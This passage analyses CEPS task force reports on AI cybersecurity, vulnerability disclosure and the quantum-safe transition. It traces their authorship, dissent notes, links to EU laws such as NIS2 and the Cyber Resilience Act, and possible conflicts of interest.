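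They saw a problem with that comparison. A vendor that learns of an ordinary flaw usually knows how to fix it. With AI, a weakness may be widely known but have no known fix, so the delay could last indefinitely. Openness also helps outsiders find errors and bias. The recommendation is only for "appropriate limitations", which leaves open the hard question of which limitations are appropriate. Since 2021 the focus has shifted from researchers' publishing habits towards companies' decisions about releasing large models. Many of the strongest models are closed, while others are free to download, and a rule for European researchers would affect few of these decisions.

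The idea of suitability testing comes from Marcus Comiter, a Harvard researcher who also spoke to the group. Before adopting an AI system, an organisation would ask how much value the system adds, how easily someone could attack it, how much damage an attack would do, what the organisation would lose without it, and whether an alternative would do the job. The test could lead to limited use under human supervision rather than a plain yes or no. Pupillo and colleagues thought this necessary because companies race to adopt AI for reputational and competitive reasons. Declaring a system's purpose would also let auditors check whether its later use matched that purpose. The idea is still sound, but harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, whose uses nobody can list in advance.

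The case for logging and auditing draws on Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin and another adviser. Bryson argues that companies sometimes compare their systems to unknowable human brains to escape regulation. But people choose a neural network's design, its training data and the tests it must pass, and they can record those choices even if nobody can explain every number inside the network.

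The report recommends keeping records of who changed what, when and why, and of where software and data came from. It recommends the most detailed logs only for life-critical systems such as surgical robots, partly to spare small firms the cost. The AI Act, proposed only weeks before the report came out, has since made logging compulsory for high-risk systems, although those duties will not apply before December 2027.

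### The four objections

All four dissent notes are about protecting AI systems, where the recommendations would put most of the work on developers and users.

| Recommendation | Proposal | Concern in the note |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Test suitability before deployment | Feasibility; testing every system would stifle innovation |
| 13 | Detect attacks on systems in use | The technology may be too immature |
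| 15e | Keep records of testing, preferably with the tests themselves | Proportionality and intrusiveness, especially under EU data protection law |
| 16 | Make models fully auditable at the point of failure | Feasibility and cost |

The objection to recommendation 12 is a strong argument against requiring a test for every system, but the rapporteurs recommended only "promoting" tests. They could have answered the objection by asking for full tests only where a failure would be dangerous, as they did with detailed logs.

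Part of the report itself supports the objectors on recommendation 13. In Taddeo's section, Pupillo and colleagues explain that attacks on AI are hard to detect because a skilful attacker may change the system's behaviour only slightly. That is a reason to fund research on detection and to avoid depending on detection in the meantime.

The note on 15e gives no example, but test material can contain personal data, and giving it to outsiders could create a new privacy problem. Restricting access to a trusted third party, as recommendation 16 proposes for audits, would reduce the risk.

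Recommendation 16 goes further than Bryson's argument can justify. A company can record, at moderate cost, how it built and tested a model. Making the model "fully auditable" at the moment of failure may also require saving its exact state and inputs, which is more expensive for a system that keeps changing.

Each note begins with "Some Task Force participants", which could mean two organisations or fifteen. Only the note on recommendation 12 gives an argument. Complaints about cost probably came from companies, but the privacy concern could have come from a digital rights group worried about personal data or from a company reluctant to show its tests to outsiders. Anonymity may have helped people speak freely, but it also prevents readers from judging whose interests lay behind an objection.

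The proposal to limit openness has no dissent note, even though the authors express many doubts about it. Dissent notes therefore don't identify every contentious recommendation.

### Who wrote the AI report

In the preface, Pupillo credits nine people besides the rapporteurs with drafting sections. Four were Bryson, Taddeo, Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy and David Clark of MIT. The other five worked for Microsoft, McAfee, Vectra, Palo Alto Networks and F-Secure, all of which sell security products. Martin Dion of the security company Kudelski, an invited speaker, supplied the basis for the chapters on threats and secure development.

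The report gained a good deal from its contributors. Clark, for example, explains that encryption alone will not protect cars that exchange traffic data, because it can protect a message from tampering but cannot stop the sender from lying. An artist once made Google Maps show a traffic jam by pulling 99 phones along a street in a wagon. F-Secure openly acknowledges in its section how little anyone can test in advance.

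Other company contributions needed more sceptical editing. Pupillo and colleagues write that AI has "dramatically reduced" the time intruders go unnoticed, citing a talk by Matt Walmsley of Vectra, which sells AI tools for detecting intruders. They also quote a Texas university's praise for an AI tool that helps student workers respond to threats, but disclose only in a footnote that the quotation comes from a Vectra case study.

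Microsoft's team wrote the section on standards and suggested there that policymakers consider voluntary standards as an alternative to regulation, except for sensitive uses. The seventeen final recommendations leave this out and call instead for certification coordinated by ENISA, so the rapporteurs evidently did not adopt everything a company gave them. Academics also had influence, since the three practices for reliable AI in recommendation 4 come almost unchanged from an article that Taddeo published with two colleagues in 2019.

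"Independent drafting" is therefore a poor description of the 2021 report, though it does not claim to follow the rules CEPS printed in 2025. Under the 2017 finance rules, CEPS-ECMI let a separate group of experts contribute text, subject to the rapporteurs' approval and editing, while ordinary members could only comment on drafts. In 2021, members wrote whole sections. Footnotes usually identify the contributor, so readers can discount a vendor's account of its own market. In the 2025 preface, Pupillo credits members with commenting on sections but no longer with drafting them, which is closer to the printed rules.

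Members who have described their part publicly sound satisfied, though any whose comments the rapporteurs ignored would have less reason to publish an account. Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights organisation, joined the AI group in September 2019. It thanked the authors for "excellent collaboration" and for acknowledging its contribution to the chapter on privacy, and said that it had used the meetings to promote human rights. The report does thank its representative, Eleftherios Chelioudakis, in a footnote. QISS, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, says that Jančiūtė "comprehensively contributed" to the 2025 group, which fits the thanks she received for commenting on the draft. Neither organisation says that it agreed with every recommendation.

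## How the reports reach EU institutions, and what became of them

EU institutions have no duty to respond to a CEPS task force report, but some officials have usually attended the group's meetings before the report comes out, and the group may already have sent them drafts or comments. Pupillo has also worked on studies for the Commission and ENISA on some of the same subjects. His ideas probably had a better chance of reaching EU law through those studies than through the reports.

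### A draft for Parliament

The 2018 task force on software flaws had the closest ties to lawmakers. Its chair, Marietje Schaake, was a sitting member of the European Parliament. Three Commission officials and one from the Council's secretariat also took part. While the group met, Parliament and the Council were considering the Cybersecurity Act, a proposal to strengthen ENISA and create European security certificates for technology.

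The full report was due in April 2018, too late for a parliamentary vote expected on 28 March, so the group rushed out an interim version, as Pupillo explained in CyberScoop's *EU needs one set of vulnerability disclosure rules, says expert task force*. It also presented its conclusions at a roundtable in Parliament. An interim report can be more useful than a finished one if it arrives while MEPs can still turn its recommendations into amendments.

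Although the group included officials, Lucie Krahulcova, who represented the digital rights organisation Access Now, told CyberScoop that the Commission had "brushed us off" over disclosure.

### What the 2018 report asked for

The first part of the report covers coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), which gives vendors time to fix a flaw before its details become public. Whoever finds the flaw can report it to the vendor or to a coordinator, such as a national computer emergency response team.

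The main obstacle was criminal law. In 2017 a young Hungarian found that he could set his own price for a Budapest transport ticket by pressing the F12 key. He reported the flaw to the operator, which accused him of a cyberattack. Police questioned him, and the authorities dropped the case only after a public outcry, according to Access Now's *The EU needs to get serious about fixing vulnerabilities*.

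Pupillo and colleagues wanted an exception for such researchers in the EU's 2013 directive on cybercrime, which member states had written into national law in very different ways. They expected a revision to take years, so they advised countries to follow the Dutch example in the meantime. The Netherlands had developed a disclosure policy by 2013, and its prosecutors consider a hacker's intent.

The second part of the report covers software flaws that governments find or buy. A government that keeps a flaw secret can use it for spying or police work, but everyone who uses the software stays exposed. In a government disclosure decision process (GDDP), ministries with different interests decide together whether to tell the vendor.

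The report's model was the American process, in which an agency that learns of a flaw notifies a secretariat. The secretariat informs the other agencies within a day. They have five days to respond and, if they disagree, another seven to discuss the matter before it goes to a review board. The government must reconsider any decision to keep a flaw secret at least once a year.

Pupillo and colleagues proposed stricter rules for Europe, with a review every six months, a secretariat in a civilian agency, regular public reporting and immediate disclosure as the default. Their February draft did not yet include that default. They addressed these proposals to national governments because EU institutions have no authority over national intelligence agencies.

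### What became law

Two later EU laws cover many of the same topics as the 2018 report. *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, sets security duties for critical sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers software and connected devices and ties their security to the CE mark, which manufacturers use to declare that a product meets EU rules.

| 2018 recommendation | Position in late 2026 | Evidence of a link |
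|---|---|---|
| Give ENISA a role in CVD, including guidelines, training and a team of friendly hackers | The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 has ENISA help with voluntary disclosure policies; it creates no team of hackers | The group presented its draft in Parliament during the negotiations |
| Have ENISA run a European reporting portal that accepts anonymous reports | Under Article 12 of NIS2, national response teams take reports, anonymous ones included, and ENISA runs a European vulnerability database | Pupillo worked on a study for the revision, but Commission researchers had already proposed an EU centre |
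| Protect researchers by amending the 2013 cybercrime directive | The directive still has no such exception | None |
| Build vulnerability handling into the CE mark | The Cyber Resilience Act does so, with full effect from December 2027 | Pupillo worked on two preparatory studies |
| Set up a GDDP in every member state | No EU law requires one | Mozilla, a member, used the report to lobby for ENISA to help |

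None of these laws cites the report, but EU laws rarely cite outside research, so the lack of a citation is weak evidence that the report had no influence. Similarities between the laws and the report are also weak evidence of influence, because others had asked for the same things, some of them earlier. ENISA published a guide to good practice in January 2016. A year later the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, held a workshop that called for an independent EU coordinator and a pilot vulnerability centre. On 13 September 2017, two weeks before the task force's first meeting, the Commission itself called for conditions that would allow CVD across the member states.

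Joint Research Centre staff had presented their workshop's conclusions at CEPS in June 2017, and one of them, Laurent Beslay, joined the task force. So part of what the task force proposed to the Commission had come from the Commission's own researchers.

In the clearest case of lobbying with the report, Mozilla cited it in *A step forward for government vulnerability disclosure in Europe* when urging lawmakers to let ENISA advise governments on GDDP. The wording of the final Cybersecurity Act is broad enough to allow this, although Mozilla had been making the argument for years. The technology trade association CCIA also lobbied for consistent government disclosure across the EU, and the software association BSA wanted European CVD to draw on industry practice.

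The portal is rather different from the one Pupillo and his colleagues proposed, in which ENISA would analyse each flaw, contact the vendor and make sure the flaw was repaired. NIS2 instead makes national response teams the intermediaries, and ENISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the European database, which the agency opened in May 2025, as a register of flaws that are already public. As an expert points out in Help Net Security's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is now an EU obligation*, the directive requires the response teams to receive reports but does not require companies to make them. From September 2026, however, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

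The CE mark recommendation is the closest match. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to have and enforce a coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy, according to HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes. The recommendation was added after the February draft. It probably came from Ross Anderson, a member of the advisory board. The report cites a 2017 paper he co-wrote on certifying connected devices.

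Legal protection for researchers made the least progress, although an official from the Commission's home affairs department, which is responsible for the cybercrime directive, belonged to the group. The preamble to NIS2 encourages member states not to prosecute researchers, but it does not bind them. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber Disarmament*, finds that protection is still only partly harmonised at EU level and remains fragmented among countries. ENISA's role may also change again under the European Commission's proposals to replace the Cybersecurity Act and amend NIS2 (*Impact Assessment Report*, 2026).

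### Paid studies for the Commission and ENISA

On his CV, Pupillo lists himself as task leader on four official studies related to these laws. A task leader runs one part of a study, usually alongside other contractors.

| Study | Client | Dates | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision of the NIS Directive, the predecessor of NIS2 | Commission | April – November 2020 | Proposal for NIS2, December 2020 |
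| Security requirements for ICT products | Commission | October 2020 – May 2021 | Proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, September 2022 |
| Vulnerability disclosure policies and databases | ENISA | April – November 2021 | ENISA report, April 2022 |
| Preparation of the Cyber Resilience Act | Commission | February – December 2022 | The same proposal, published before this work ended |

The first two studies fell entirely within the life of the AI task force, and the third overlapped with it for about two months.

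CEPS shared the NIS contract with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. According to CEPS's *Study to review the NIS Directive*, its role was to identify "novel policy concepts and measures" that the existing directive lacked. The Commission's impact assessment for NIS2 drew on the study's surveys before the contractors delivered their final report. The proposal then gave national response teams a role in coordinated vulnerability disclosure and provided for a European vulnerability database. Pupillo had recommended similar measures in 2018. The evidence of CEPS's influence is circumstantial, since Commission staff already favoured similar ideas, but the contract was a much more direct opportunity to influence the law than a think tank report.

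The link to ENISA is firmer, because ENISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policies in the EU* (2022) lists Pupillo, Carolina Polito and a third CEPS researcher among its nine contributors. It found that four countries had a national policy, up from the two Schaake had counted in 2018, and that nine had not started on one. ENISA recommended that countries adopt such policies, define the role of ethical hackers in law and give researchers incentives to take part. All three recommendations closely resemble ones in the task force's 2018 report. Pupillo worked on both reports, so ENISA's is not independent confirmation of the task force's views.

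The overlap in dates also creates possible conflicts of interest. In 2020 Pupillo was coordinating a group with company members while working on rules that would bind some of them. Microsoft, for instance, sells cloud services, which the NIS Directive already covered. As a consultant, he could also assess ideas he had promoted as a coordinator. No evidence has emerged that either problem affected a study.

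Some safeguards applied. Standard EU service contracts require contractors to avoid conflicts of interest and to report any that arise. CEPS carried out the NIS study with two other contractors, ICF and Wavestone. Their *Study to support the review of Directive (EU) 2016/1148* states that it followed the Commission's guidelines for evaluating and preparing laws. Commission officials also took part in the AI group, so the Commission almost certainly knew about it. It is unconfirmed whether CEPS formally declared the group's corporate funding. Outsiders could judge such studies more easily if contractors listed the companies paying for their other work on the same subject.

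### The AI checklist and the AI Act

In January 2020 Pupillo and colleagues published an evaluation of a pilot checklist that organisations could use to test whether their AI systems were trustworthy, produced by the Commission's expert group on AI. They suggested changes after asking whether its questions matched existing law, suited different levels of risk and were practical for small firms. They also asked whether the checklist accounted for the differences between attacks on AI and ordinary cyberattacks, and whether it would create obstacles for industry.

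The pilot had mentioned data pollution and cyberattacks in general terms, while the expert group's final list of July 2020 named three attacks on AI models, including the poisoning of training data. The task force was only one possible source of this change, since more than 350 participants had commented on the pilot and researchers had been describing these attacks for years. The official feedback period had closed in December 2019, but Commission officials heard the task force's evaluation the following month.

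The published AI report cannot have shaped the Commission's proposal for the AI Act. The Commission made the proposal on 21 April 2021, and Pupillo and his colleagues announced their report the same day, saying that publication was still weeks away. Earlier contacts with officials might have influenced the proposal.

In the announcement, they welcomed the proposed security requirements but wanted more detail, including "cyber-secure pedigrees" for the software and data used to build a system. The final Act of 2024 adds a related requirement to guard against tampering with pre-trained components, but by then Parliament and the Council had received three years of advice from many other people.

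### The quantum-safe report

The most recent task force commented on an official plan before finishing its own report. In June 2025 the NIS Cooperation Group, in which member states, the Commission and ENISA coordinate cybersecurity policy, published a roadmap for the move to post-quantum cryptography (PQC). It set target dates of 2030 for high-risk uses and 2035 for medium-risk ones. CEPS's *Task Force comments to the NIS Cooperation Group ‘Coordinated Implementation Roadmap’* (2025) supports those dates but asks for many other changes, including these:

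- State that quantum computers threaten public-key encryption, which strangers use to agree on secret keys and to sign documents, rather than all encryption.
- Fully adopt three algorithms standardised in the United States: ML-KEM for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures.
- Let countries and companies work on several stages at once.
- Explain how the EU will harmonise national plans, and what happens to those who miss the deadlines.
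- Give guidance on estimating costs.
- Set up a public-private observatory under ENISA to monitor progress.

The comments look more like a collection of members' wishes than a common position. On one page, the group asks policymakers to avoid "prescriptive regulations" and links to a blog post by Microsoft, one of its members. On the same page, it also asks for citizen assemblies and for civil society groups to be "co-leaders" of the transition, proposals that presumably came from someone other than Microsoft.

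The roadmap's dates came first, so the task force cannot take credit for them. In December CEPS was still asking for more parallel work, and it is unconfirmed whether the Cooperation Group has since changed its text in response.

The December report makes ten general recommendations and sixteen for banks, public administrations and the defence sector. It advises organisations to design systems that can switch encryption methods, to press suppliers for dates, and to start their inventories with the most important uses. It recommends making new public systems, such as the EU's digital identity wallet, quantum-safe from the start. It also advises upgrading key exchange before signatures, because attackers can store encrypted messages now and read them once they have a quantum computer.

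CEPS presented the report at a public event. The speakers listed in CEPS's *Strengthening the EU transition to quantum safe* include the MEP Brando Benifei, a Commission head of unit, a director of the European Defence Agency, and people from Microsoft, Santander, EY, Deloitte and IBM. Any effect on EU policy is unconfirmed.

The report also considers what would happen if PQC turned out to be weak. In one scenario, mathematicians slowly find a way to break an algorithm such as Kyber, the basis of ML-KEM, with ordinary computers. Organisations using hybrid encryption, which combines a new algorithm with an older one, would stay safe for a while because an attacker would have to break both. In the other scenario, someone secretly has a quantum computer that can break today's encryption. If PQC failed as well, organisations could fall back on secret keys exchanged in advance.

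Hybrid encryption offers this double protection only against ordinary computers. Once a quantum computer can break the older algorithm, security depends entirely on the new one. Pre-shared keys avoid this dependence, but organisations have to distribute them before the emergency.

CEPS suggested that if Kyber were broken, organisations could switch to another finalist from the American competition that selected it. But three of the four finalists for key exchange, including Kyber, rely on the mathematics of structured lattices, so a single new attack might affect them all. In the September comments, CEPS expected HQC, an alternative that does not use lattices, to miss the EU's deadlines. If it does, many organisations may reach those deadlines without a backup method of key exchange based on different mathematics.
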